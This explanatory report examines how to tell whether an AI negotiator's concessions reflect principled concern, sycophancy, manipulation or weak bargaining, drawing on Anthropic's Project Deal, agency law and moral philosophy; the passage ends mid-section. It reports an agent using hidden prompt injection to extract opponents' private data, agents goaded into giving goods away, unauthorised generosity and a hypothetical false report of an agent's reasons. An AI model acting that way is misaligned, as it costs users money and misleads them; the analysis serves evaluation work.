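# How to tell whether an AI negotiator's concessions are principled or a failure to represent its user

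## Why a poor deal by an AI negotiator is hard to interpret

An AI negotiator is a software agent that bargains for a person, called the user in this report and the "principal" in law and economics. The person or agent on the other side is the counterparty. Most current AI negotiators run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. They negotiate in ordinary sentences, making offers and responding to the counterparty's arguments until one side accepts or walks away.

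An AI agent will sometimes get its user a worse deal than it could have, and there can be good reasons for this. People often accept a worse deal than they could get because they like the seller or because the last twenty dollars matter more to the other person, and an agent might do the same on its user's behalf. It might also have negotiated badly. An evaluator usually starts with a price and a chat log, and neither helps much in determining which of these happened.

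### The $900 bicycle

Suppose a user wants a second-hand bicycle and would pay up to $1,000 for it. The seller would accept as little as $600. Neither knows the other's figure. The user's agent writes to the seller, who is friendly and mentions that the money is for rent. After a few messages, the agent agrees to pay $900.

The worst price a party would still accept rather than walk away is that party's reservation price: $1,000 for the user, $600 for the seller. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no sale. The gap of $400 is the surplus, the total gain that the deal creates, and the price decides how the two sides divide it. At $900 the user gains $100 and the seller gains $300. The user's share of surplus is therefore

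(1,000 − 900) / (1,000 − 600) = 0.25.

A price of $800 would have given the user a share of 0.5, and $640 a share of 0.9. The share is more informative than the price, because the same $900 would have been a good result for the user, with a share of about 0.83, if the seller's floor had been $880.

An agent's mandate is what the user has authorised it to seek, concede and disclose. "Buy me that bicycle, up to $1,000" is a minimal mandate that sets a price ceiling but doesn't cover how hard to bargain or what to do if the seller turns out to be short of money. If an agent paid $1,100, an evaluator could fault it for breaking its instructions without knowing its motives. The agent that paid $900 broke no explicit instruction, so the evaluator has to ask why it paid that much.

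One possible answer is that the agent cared about the seller. A simple way to put a number on such concern is the counterparty weight, w, the share of the agent's concern, from 0 to 1, that goes to the counterparty's gain rather than the user's. In its plainest form, the agent tries to make this sum as large as possible:

(1 − w) × user's gain + w × counterparty's gain.

At w = 0 only the user counts, at w = 0.5 the two count equally, and at w = 1 the agent works for the seller. The sum has a consequence that is easy to miss. Raising the price by one dollar takes a dollar from the user and hands it to the seller, which changes the total by w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1. That is negative for any w below 0.5. So an agent that gives a quarter of its concern to the seller would still, dollar for dollar, rather pay less. For concern to explain the $900, the agent must either weigh the seller at least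 as heavily as its own user or treat a dollar as worth more to somebody who needs rent money than to somebody buying a bicycle. At w = 0.25 the seller's dollar would have to count at least three times as much. (Why the agent would then stop at $900 and not go on to $1,000 needs a further reason, such as the size of the rent bill.)

Anyone who knows both reservation prices can calculate the share from the outcome, but nobody can infer the weight from it, because the weight describes what the agent was aiming for. An agent with w = 0 can finish with a share of 0.25 just because it negotiates badly.

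### Four ways of arriving at $900

The flattering explanation is that the agent could have pushed the price down to about $700 but stopped out of concern for the seller, whose rent was at stake.

An AI negotiator may get a poor deal simply because it bargains badly. It may have opened too high, taken the asking price as its reference point, or counted any reduction as a success. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000. The buyer's agent closed at $900, which was $400 over budget. Nothing in the iPhone case suggests that the agent conceded out of sympathy for the seller. In the same study, weaker agents acting for sellers lost up to 14% of profit compared with negotiations between agents of equal ability.

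Sycophancy is yielding to please someone or avoid friction, regardless of the merits. A sycophantic agent pays $900 because the seller is pleasant and another counteroffer might spoil the mood. The seller's need for rent money doesn't affect the agent's decision, so it would have conceded just as much to an equally pleasant seller who wanted the money for a holiday.

Manipulation means swaying the agent with pressure, false claims or hidden instructions rather than relevant reasons. The seller may have no rent to pay, for example, and may have learned that hard-luck stories work on chatbots. Experiments with AI shopkeepers suggest that people find such tactics quickly. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists in the Wall Street Journal newsroom talked an AI agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory.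 AI agents can also manipulate each other. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, one of the most effective agents in a negotiation competition at MIT hid instructions in its messages that pushed opposing agents into handing over private information, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

These explanations can overlap. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that a modified Claude ran in the lunchroom of Anthropic, Claude's developer. Employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The goading was manipulation, and an agent that is eager to please is presumably easier to goad. A liar can also exploit real concern for others. An agent that gives weight to someone's need to pay rent will give the same weight to an invented need, unless it has some way of checking.

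All four accounts lead to the same $900 price and the same share of 0.25, so we can't tell them apart from the price. Calculating the share more precisely or estimating the seller's floor more accurately would not help, because each account fully explains how much the user gave up.

The conversation may not show why an agent accepted a poor deal. Suppose the agent's last message thanked the seller for being so open about the rent and said it was happy to settle at $900. A concerned agent could have written that, and so could an agent that had run out of counteroffers, since language models tend to end conversations courteously however they have gone. A sycophantic agent would probably write it too, as would a manipulated agent that had accepted the seller's story. A warm tone may not even be a sign of soft bargaining. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, from the Swedish news site Realtid, describes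 a study by Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm and empathetic agents consistently did better in it than cold and ruthless ones.

### What a human representative would owe the user

When an agent overpays, its user is out of pocket whatever the reason, but the law on human representatives has long treated the reason as important. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), a law article, starts from the common-law definition of agency as a consensual relationship in which one person, the principal, gives another the power to act for them and keeps a right of control. French law calls such an arrangement a mandate. Its rules have been in the Civil Code since 1804, and as Clubic explains, the representative may do nothing outside the mandate's limits.

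Within those limits, a representative owes a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Care means doing the work with the competence and diligence expected of someone in that job. Someone hired by a friend to buy a bicycle should find out what similar bicycles sell for, and should ask a question or two before believing a convenient story. Forgetting to look up the going rate is careless, however devoted the buyer is to the friend. Loyalty means acting for the client's benefit in the matter at hand, rather than one's own or somebody else's. A buyer's representative who takes a secret commission from the seller is disloyal even if the price is good.

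Neither duty requires a lawyer to be nasty or permits fraud against the other side. Both allow generosity, because the client can always authorise it. A lawyer who thinks a client ought to leave something for the other party can say so, and the client decides.

These duties apply differently to the four $900 agents. Weak bargaining is a lapse of care. Concern for the seller, if the user never authorised it, is a problem of loyalty because the agent spent the user's money for someone else's benefit, however decent the cause. Sycophancy is harder to classify. A human who overpays to escape an awkward silence has put personal comfort ahead of the client, which looks disloyal, and has also done the job poorly. A representative who believes a false story without checking it has most likely been careless, though some lies would fool anyone. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe these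 duties as a solicitor does, and they serve here only as a standard for judging its conduct. Whether an agent acted out of kindness is a separate question from whether unauthorised kindness can earn moral credit.

### Project Deal

AI agents have already bargained over real goods without human supervision. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) reports on a week-long classified-ads market that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave, and Anthropic used the answers to write the agent's instructions. The agents then traded on Slack without asking their users for approval, and the users could not step in.

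Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead, and nobody knew about the difference until the end. Only one of the all-Opus runs was binding. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people brought the physical goods, including the snowboard and the bag of ping-pong balls.

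In the two mixed runs, 44 items sold both times, once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent, and Opus obtained $3.64 more on average. A regression over all 782 completed deals from the four runs, which compared each item with itself, estimated Opus's advantage at $2.68 for sellers and $2.45 for buyers. These differences are sizable relative to the median price of $12. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, because completed deals are not a random sample.

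Models were assigned to users at random, and each user's instructions stayed the same, so the model is a credible cause of the gap. The data don't show which property of the model is responsible. Anthropic treats the gap as a difference in agent quality, which probably explains most of it. But a model that was just as skilled as the other but gave in more readily to pleasant strangers would produce the same figures.

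The sale of a broken folding bicycle shows why a poor deal is hard to interpret. Rowan, the participant buying it, had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. When Opus represented the seller, it asked for $75, listened to the cowboy's many complaints of hardship, and settled at $65. When Haiku represented the same seller against the same buyer, the bicycle sold for $38. Haiku may have bargained badly, or it may have softened towards the cowboy. If sympathy did lower the price, it was based on a false claim, because the hardship was invented for the persona Rowan had requested. The two prices are consistent with either explanation.

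Whether a poor deal counts as a failure also depends on the user's instructions. Another participant, Mark, was trading with colleagues and wanted them to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". Brian told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. If both agents had overpaid by $5 for the same lamp, Mark's would arguably have followed its instructions, while Brian's would have failed.

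Instructions like Brian's made little measurable difference to what people got. Items from sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics sold for roughly $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the effect shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Anyone comparing only raw prices would have credited the aggressive instructions. This is a good reason to measure results against what the parties wanted and would have accepted, as the share of surplus does.

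Users did not notice that Haiku, the weaker agent, was costing them money. Anthropic asked them to rate the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides and either end meant unfair to one side. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance alone would produce fairly often. With so few people, the survey cannot prove that users are unable to tell how good their agent is, but it suggests that waiting for complaints is a poor way to find bad deals. These users could see the results of all four runs when they answered, whereas an ordinary customer sees a single price and never learns what the other side would have accepted.

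### Lawyers as a model

Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (September 2026), had employees in six offices trade books through Claude agents. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, Realtid reports, and the other half were also told to see that everybody got a book they liked. The considerate agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, according to Clubic, yet ruthlessness improved results by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus improved them by 0.12. In that market, at least, a disappointing result was a better reason to suspect a weaker model than considerate instructions. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books matched its user's on only 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so an agent could also give up a book its user wanted while conceding nothing by its own ranking.

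In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. Two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, cited in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, said it wants to understand how lawyers represent a client while respecting fair outcomes. Anthropic declined to comment. The sources described work on "negotiating norms" for cases where users' interests conflict. Open questions include how often an agent should check back with its user for guidance, and how far it should trust the other agent without becoming steadily more suspicious.

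According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers point out in their account of the book swap that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need an equivalent certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A duty to seek the best price would make the $900 bicycle deal look bad whatever the agent's reasons. Under a standard closer to the lawyer's, which respects a fair outcome, the deal would be more open to debate. The company appears to be interested in both standards.

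According to the Financial Times's sources, one idea under discussion is a signed document in which the user confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid compares it to a power of attorney. For the bicycle, such a document might have allowed the agent to pay up to $100 above the best price it could get if the seller was in real difficulty. An evaluator would then know how much extra the user had agreed to pay to help the seller, but would still have to find out whether the agent could have got the bicycle for $800 and whether the rent affected the price it paid.

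## Deciding what would count as a principled concession

Even when a signed document permits some generosity, an evaluator has to decide what would count as generosity in an AI agent, preferably before running any tests. An evaluator who has already seen the results can easily settle on a definition that the agent's kind words about the rent satisfy or, if annoyed by the $900, can settle on one that no agent could meet.

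A principled concession is one that the agent could have avoided and that it made because of the counterparty's real interests. Four conditions make this precise enough to test:

1. The agent could have got its user a better deal.
2. The concession responds to what the counterparty really stands to gain and to what it costs the user.
3. Flattery and pressure do not move it.
4. The agent treats like cases alike.

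### Why each condition is needed

Suppose an agent gives way only to sellers in real need, gives more when the need is greater, ignores compliments and applies the same rule to everyone. It stops bargaining at $900 to leave the bicycle's owner something for the rent. But suppose also that, unlike in the original example, the owner had another buyer waiting and would not have sold for less than $900. The agent's attitude is fine, but it has conceded nothing, because no lower price was available. A lender who forgives a debt he could never have collected is in much the same position. So is an agent that would have ended up paying $900 however hard it tried, even if the seller would have taken $600.

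The evaluator wants to know why the user lost money, and an agent with no available alternative gave up nothing that the user could have had. This is true even if people can deserve credit for things they could not have avoided. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that someone can be morally responsible for an act even if, unknown to them, something would have forced them into it anyway, and he may be right.

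The same condition excludes agents that have no choice by design. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who send AI agents to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each does better by exploiting a cooperative opponent. One of the two available AIs can only cooperate. Ao and Wu call it "moral" only because of that restriction, and add that it need not have preferences. The person who chose this AI may deserve some credit for the cooperation, but the AI could not have done otherwise.

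An agent that conceded $100 to every seller would fail only at responding to sellers' interests. It would not be swayed by charm or give anyone special treatment, but it would concede the same $100 to a warehouse with 400 bicycles as to someone behind on the rent. The agent also has to consider the cost to its user. Spending $100 of the user's money to save the seller a five-minute walk would serve the seller's interests, but $100 is far too much for so small a benefit.

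An agent that always splits the surplus evenly is a harder case. It would pay $800 if the seller's floor were $600 and $940 if the floor were $880, so its price depends on what each side gains but not on the rent. Many people consider an equal split fair, and such an agent can pass.

A concession to an invented need does not count as principled, because the counterparty's real interests did not call for it. Most people would judge a human who gave money to a convincing fraud less harshly, admiring the generosity and regretting the mistake. An evaluator can take the same view of the agent's general disposition, provided the agent asked reasonable questions, while still recording that this $200 did not help anyone pay rent.

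Flattery needs its own condition because an agent can respond to it systematically. An agent might pay $100 extra when a seller is behind on the rent and another $50 to any seller who praises its understanding. Its concessions rise and fall with need, and it pays every flatterer the same, so it would meet the other conditions. Pressure is less clear-cut because it often carries information. "I'll lose my flat on Friday" puts pressure on the agent but, if true, is also a strong reason to concede. The agent may respond to the fact, but it should not pay more because the seller has repeated it six times. A credible threat to sell to somebody else is also a proper reason to raise an offer, although an agent that does so is simply bargaining.

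Finally, suppose an agent gives $100 to a seller called Daniel and nothing to a seller called Dmitri, who owes the same rent and describes it in the same words. Neither seller flattered or pressured the agent. The concession to Daniel looks fine by itself, and only the comparison shows that something other than need decides who gets help. Chance can also make concessions inconsistent. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same agent facing the same seller may concede $100 on one run and $60 on the next. An evaluator should decide beforehand how much variation to accept. For example, helping in nine runs out of ten is arguably consistent enough to count as a policy, but helping in five is hard to distinguish from chance.

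### Generosity with someone else's money

An agent can meet all four conditions and still have had no right to make the concession. An accountant who sends a client's tax refund to famine relief may feel real compassion for people who need the money far more than the client does, but the client has still lost the refund. An evaluator has to determine separately whether the accountant was sincere and whether the client had agreed.

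A concession can therefore be principled and authorised, principled but unauthorised, or not principled. If the agent fails the four conditions, its concession is not principled, even if the user had approved of generosity. For example, if the user allowed the agent to give up $100 to help a seller in difficulty, and the agent lost $100 through poor bargaining, it stayed within its mandate but was not being generous.

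Sometimes the user explicitly permits concessions, as with the agents in Anthropic's book exchange that were instructed to make sure everybody got a book they liked. Sometimes an evaluator can infer permission. Mark, the Project Deal participant who wanted to come across as nice, had presumably accepted that niceness might cost him a few dollars. A price ceiling is much weaker evidence of permission. An agent told it can spend "up to $1,000" may pay $900 if it has to, but few people who name a ceiling mean that the agent may give away whatever it saves.

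An agent might also reason that its user is kind and would want to help with the rent. OpenAI considers this sort of reasoning in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. The company warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, in passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* by the newsletter writer thezvi. The model may raise things the user has overlooked and help the user think them through, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. By that standard, an agent's confidence in its user's kindness is not permission, even if the confidence is well founded.

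An AI negotiator can turn an unauthorised concession into an authorised one by asking the user first, but the question has to include the price the other side would probably accept. "The seller would probably take $700 but is behind on the rent; would you like to offer more?" gives the user a real choice. If the user only says yes to "The seller wants $900, shall I accept?", they have agreed to the purchase but not to being generous, because they weren't told they could probably pay less.

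Telling the user about a concession afterwards does less to justify it than asking first. Under American agency law, a principal can ratify an unauthorised act, but ordinarily the ratification binds only a principal who knew the material facts. A user who hears the whole story and approves can therefore adopt the deal. The agent still acted without permission, however, and an evaluator judging its conduct should record the concession as unauthorised. Approval is also worth less when the sale is already binding and the user can do little about it. Prompt disclosure still counts in the agent's favour because the user can change the instructions before the next purchase, while concealment would be dishonest as well as disloyal. But disclosure doesn't show that the concession was principled, since an agent that merely gave in could report it just as promptly.

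### Lawyers' rules

Many users won't say how generous they want the negotiator to be, so an evaluator needs a default. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most American states have adapted, provide one for lawyers. Rule 1.2 gives the client the authority to set the objectives and decide whether to settle. Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to keep the client informed, which normally includes promptly passing on a settlement offer unless the client has already said what would be acceptable. Rule 2.1 allows a lawyer who feels sorry for the other side to raise that as a moral consideration when advising the client.

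A lawyer also owes the other side honesty, within limits. Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. According to the official comment, lawyers generally have no duty to tell an opponent helpful facts, and by convention a claim about the price a client would accept is not ordinarily a statement of material fact. A lawyer buying the bicycle could keep quiet about the $1,000 limit and might be allowed to say that the client would never go above $700. An AI agent with stricter standards of honesty could not make the $700 claim. If it paid more as a result, the evaluator should attribute the extra cost to its honesty rather than to concern for the seller.

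Under the comment to Rule 1.3, which deals with diligence, lawyers also don't have to press for every advantage, and they may have some professional discretion over means. That covers agreeing to a short delay or declining to humiliate a witness. It would be a stretch to read it as permission to spend a client's money on the other side's expenses, such as rent.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

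*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude, defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes them from people whose interests Claude should give weight to without acting for them, such as the other party in a negotiation. Claude should be honest and considerate towards that party, "but without representing their interests in the negotiation". If the other party uses an AI agent, Claude need not follow the agent's instructions. Claude should be courteous to the agent while it remains courteous, and may become suspicious if it turns adversarial.

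Giving weight to a seller's interests is in some tension with not representing the seller. The most natural reading is that Claude should treat the seller considerately, without lying or bullying, but leave the price to the user. A looser reading would let Claude make small concessions that matter a lot to the seller. Anthropic doesn't specify how much weight the seller's interests should get. It does ask Claude to consider standards the user holds but hasn't mentioned, without assuming more than is reasonable, and to ask when an instruction is truly ambiguous. Claude should probably ask the user before conceding two hundred dollars to help a stranger pay rent.

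OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values on which its revised Model Spec rests. The first is faithfulness to human intent, which the company describes as the foundation of its approach. Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A seller short of rent money is presumably among those affected, but an agent could attend to her circumstances simply by telling its user about them.

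OpenAI is stricter about limits the user has agreed to. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes ChatGPT booking a business trip to London with a $4,000 cap and 24 hours to finish. It may not go beyond the agreed terms, even to benefit the user. In another example, the user wants ChatGPT to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. It would be odd to let an agent exceed its limits to benefit a stranger when it may not do so to benefit its own user.

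Neither company's text shows what its agents will do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec. An evaluator can use these documents to determine whether a concession was authorised, but not why the agent made it.

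### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued over how much discretion a representative should have. Delegates do what the people they represent would do, while trustees follow their own judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them.

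An AI agent acting as a trustee could serve its user by paying more than it must. If the seller lives next door, a friendly relationship may be worth more to the user than $50, even if the user hasn't thought of it. Paying a stranger's rent for the stranger's sake wouldn't serve the user, so even Burke's argument doesn't support it. To justify that payment, the agent would have to claim that its user would, on reflection, rather be generous.

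There is some evidence that models are unreliable judges of such things. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, generated 100 fictional American voters and had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic decide how each should vote. As delegates, the models predicted the person's vote. As trustees, they estimated how well each option would serve that person. In one version they scored each option as

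α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of the short term, and the option with the higher score got the vote.

On contested issues, the trustee votes drifted towards the models' default opinions, which they gave when no voter was mentioned. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default opinion for 57% of voters when it acted as a delegate, and for 72% when it acted as a trustee and the long term dominated. For GPT-4o the figures were 63% and 83%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On questions where experts largely agree, trustee votes moved towards the experts' view, with support for limiting carbon emissions rising from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' default opinions already agreed with the experts on all of those questions, so the same drift towards the defaults may explain this shift.

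The voters were fictional and no one was negotiating, so the percentages don't carry over to negotiation, but the mechanism might. An agent asked what its user would want on reflection may answer with its own view of how generous to be and sincerely attribute that view to the user.

### Loyalty or some weight for the other side

Someone who favours strict loyalty would have the agent seek the best deal that law and honesty allow, and leave generosity to the user. The user loses little, since they can authorise a gift in a single sentence. A developer that built generosity in would be moving money between strangers across a vast number of deals, according to its own idea of who deserved it. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* raises a similar worry about obedience in general, arguing that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of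 what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level.

Known generosity also attracts people who want to exploit it. Anthropic mostly prefers judgement to rules, but it accepts in its constitution that rules make sense where a lack of firm commitments would reward manipulation. Bargaining with strangers seems a clear case. In Ao and Wu's model, selfish players can see when an opponent's AI cannot defect, and they exploit it. They do better and become more common, until nobody wants the cooperative AI. This result depends partly on players having to deal with whomever they meet. When they can refuse, the cooperative AI sometimes survives. An agent that helps only where there is real need would also be much harder to exploit than an AI that has to cooperate with everybody.

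The argument for giving counterparties' interests some independent weight is that counterparties are often poorly represented. In Project Deal, users with the weaker agent did worse and didn't notice. A skilled agent dealing with a confused pensioner could stay within the law, say nothing false and still take nearly all the surplus. Many users would be ashamed of such a deal and would have forbidden it if asked.

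A modest counterparty weight would also cost users less than it might seem. An agent with a weight of 0.25 that treats a dollar as worth the same to both parties would give up something worth $5 to its user only if the seller gained more than $15. Collecting the bicycle on Friday instead of Saturday might be such a concession. A strictly loyal agent could spot the same opportunity, but it would ask for $10 off the price in return.

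The lawyers' rules and both companies' documents are closer to strict loyalty on money, but they allow for courtesy. That is a sensible default when the user has said nothing on the matter, so the agent may make small accommodations but may not deliberately agree to a higher price. An evaluator could defend a different default for an agent that a company openly advertises as leaving something for the other side, since people who choose it have arguably agreed to that. This would change which concessions count as authorised, but a badly bargained concession would still not be principled.

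### Whether an AI agent can earn moral credit

Philosophers use the term moral worth for the credit someone deserves for doing the right thing for the right sort of reason. In Immanuel Kant's best-known example, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so a child can buy from him as safely as an adult, but he does it because honesty is good for business. Kant held that such conduct accords with duty but has no moral worth. The shopkeeper's interests happen to coincide with his customers', and if cheating became profitable, he would have no reason to be honest.

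Kant held that only acts done from duty have moral worth. Nomy Arpaly disagrees in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), using the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. She thinks Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right. Julia Markovits argues similarly in "Acting for the Right Reasons" (2010) that an act has moral worth when the reasons that move the person are the reasons that justify the act. Paulina Sliwa, in "Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge" (2016), thinks this leaves too much to luck, since someone can respond to one good feature of an act without knowing whether the act is right overall. She requires the person to know that the act is right and to do it for that reason.

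These accounts can disagree about the same AI agent. Suppose an agent raises its offer because of the rent but writes in its report that $900 was the market price. Arpaly and Markovits could discount the report if the rent really was the reason for the higher offer, though the false report would be a separate fault. Sliwa would also want the agent to know that paying more was right, which includes knowing whether it had the right to give the money away.

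Unauthorised generosity ordinarily earns no moral worth on any of these accounts, because moral worth is credit for acting rightly and giving away a user's money without permission is ordinarily wrong. On Arpaly's approach, good motives can reduce the blame for a wrong act, so an agent that overpaid out of concern for the seller would be less at fault than one that did it for a secret commission. If a few unauthorised dollars would prevent serious harm and the user could not be reached, spending them might be right, and the agent could then earn full moral credit. That exception does not cover a seller's ordinary trouble paying rent when the agent can easily message the user.

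These philosophers were writing about people, who have motives. It is unclear whether a language model has any. On one view, a motive is just a stable state that makes someone respond to certain reasons, and people attribute motives to each other on roughly that basis, without access to anyone's inner life. On that view, an agent whose concessions depend on need and cost, and not on flattery, would have much of what Markovits requires. Others will say that caring about someone involves feeling something, or at least having something at stake, and that even a stable pattern of responses is not enough.

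Kant's shopkeeper is a problem for the more permissive view because his behaviour is stable too. He charges children a fair price every day. An AI agent could resemble him if it learned in training that human raters like kindness to people in need, and now concedes whenever kindness would look good. But learning kindness this way would not by itself make its concessions unprincipled, since children also learn kindness partly through praise, and many are later kind when nobody is watching. It depends on whether the agent responds to need or to approval when the two would lead to different concessions, as when a rude seller is short of money and a charming one is not.

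Markovits thinks an act can have moral worth even if the agent would have behaved badly in a similar case. Her example is a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to rescue strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him. On her view, an agent that helped Daniel because of his rent might deserve credit even though it would have ignored Dmitri. The four conditions are deliberately more demanding, because an evaluator can rarely identify the reason behind a single concession, and a user deciding whether to keep the agent needs to know how it will treat the next seller. For that purpose, if the agent responds consistently to the right reasons, the evaluator can call its concessions principled without deciding whether it has motives in any richer sense.

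## Measuring whether the user's loss became the other side's gain

Before asking about an agent's motives, an evaluator can measure how much of the user's loss the counterparty gained. That amount is the transfer, and any loss that nobody received is waste. Generosity might explain the transfer, but it cannot explain the waste, because a seller isn't helped by money the seller never received.

Suppose two flatmates are moving out and must divide their records and cookbooks. An AI agent negotiates for one of them, the user. The records (issue A) are worth $60 to the user and $20 to the other flatmate. The cookbooks (issue B) are worth $20 to the user and $60 to the other flatmate. They can also split either collection, and half a collection is worth half as much.

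If the agent trades well, the user takes the records and the flatmate takes the cookbooks, and each gains $60. If it trades badly, each gets the collection they care less about and gains only $20. Both are then $40 worse off than under the good trade, so the user's whole $40 loss is waste, and none of it went to the flatmate.

Economists call a deal Pareto efficient if no other possible deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The deal at (60, 60) is efficient, unlike the deal at (20, 20). Suppose the agent secures the records but gives the flatmate half of them. The user's gain falls to $30 and the flatmate's rises to $70. This deal is also efficient, because the flatmate already has all the cookbooks and can get from $60 to $70 only by taking records.

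The user gave up $30 in that deal and the flatmate gained only $10, but the agent had no cheaper way to give the flatmate that $10. The sensible rule is therefore to work out the least the user could have given up for the counterparty to gain what it did. That amount is the transfer, and the rest of the user's shortfall is waste. At (30, 70) the transfer is $30 and the waste is zero.

The shortfall also depends on which deal the evaluator uses for comparison. In this example, (60, 60) is enough, but a real agent's deal should be compared with one the agent could actually have got.

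### Why concern for both sides rules out waste

The agent's weighted sum of the two gains is 20 at (20, 20) and 60 at (60, 60), whatever the value of the counterparty weight w introduced in the bicycle example. An agent would therefore prefer (60, 60) to (20, 20) whether it cared only about its user, only about the flatmate, or about both in any proportion.

The same reasoning applies to any inefficient deal, since by definition some other deal would raise at least one side's gain and lower neither. An agent that gives both sides' gains positive weight would prefer that other deal because its weighted sum is higher, even if the agent counts a poor person's dollar as worth three of a rich person's. An agent that cares only about equality might reject some improvements because they help one side more than the other, but that wouldn't justify (20, 20), since (60, 60) is just as equal.

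Waste therefore has some other cause. The agent may not have noticed the trade, or it may have proposed it to a flatmate too stubborn or confused to accept. An evaluator can rule out a difficult flatmate by using a simulated counterparty that accepts any improvement. The agent may also have misunderstood its own user. In Anthropic's book exchange, agents often ranked their users' preferences in the wrong order, and an agent that thinks its user prefers cookbooks will give up the records in good faith. The evaluator can prevent this misunderstanding by stating the user's values in the instructions.

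### The price of giving

The price of giving is the amount the user gives up for each dollar the counterparty receives. Handing over the cookbooks costs the user $20 and brings the flatmate $60, so the price is one third. Handing over the records costs the user $60 and brings the flatmate $20, so the price is 3.

If the price is p, giving one dollar to the counterparty adds w to the agent's sum and takes away (1 − w) × p. The agent gains by giving when

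w > p / (1 + p).

The threshold is 0.25 for the cookbooks and 0.75 for the records. It is 0.5 for a single price, as with the bicycle, where each dollar one side gains costs the other exactly a dollar.

An agent that could divide the collections however it liked, and chose (60, 60), has a weight between 0.25 and 0.75. It would have kept the cookbooks as well if its weight were lower, and given the records away if it were higher. Giving away only half of the records is slightly odd, because a weight above 0.75 makes every record worth giving. An agent that does this must either have a weight of exactly 0.75, which makes it indifferent, or think that the first few records matter more to the flatmate than the rest.

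In a negotiation, though, the agent can't divide things however it likes. No flatmate would agree to (80, 0), so even an agent that gives the flatmate's interests no weight may hand over the cookbooks to get the records. Stopping at (60, 60) is therefore no evidence that the weight is at least 0.25. The upper limit is more reliable because people seldom refuse gifts. If an agent gives away the records to a flatmate who would have been satisfied with the cookbooks, it either gives the flatmate's interests at least three times the weight of its own user's or, as is usually more likely, has made a mistake.

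Calculating a weight also requires a common scale for the two sides' gains, such as dollars. An evaluator can detect waste without one, because knowing which deals each side prefers is enough to tell that both flatmates would rather swap.

### Why haggling over one price hides waste

Every price between $600 and $1,000 for the bicycle is efficient, because any change that helps the buyer costs the seller the same amount. At $900, the user pays $100 more than in an even split, and the seller gains that $100, whatever the agent's reasons for conceding. The negotiators can waste value only by failing to reach a deal, which loses the whole $400 surplus, or by taking so long that the delay reduces the surplus.

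Failed deals do separate some agents from others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, introduced a test called TERMS-Bench, in which 13 language models each haggled over a price in 1,800 simulated negotiations. The counterparty was a program that followed fixed rules and had a secret reservation price. In 1,200 of the negotiations a deal was possible. The researchers knew both reservation prices, so they could calculate what share of the surplus each model secured, counting a failed deal as zero. Since a price deal divides the whole surplus between the two sides, subtraction gives the rest of the split:

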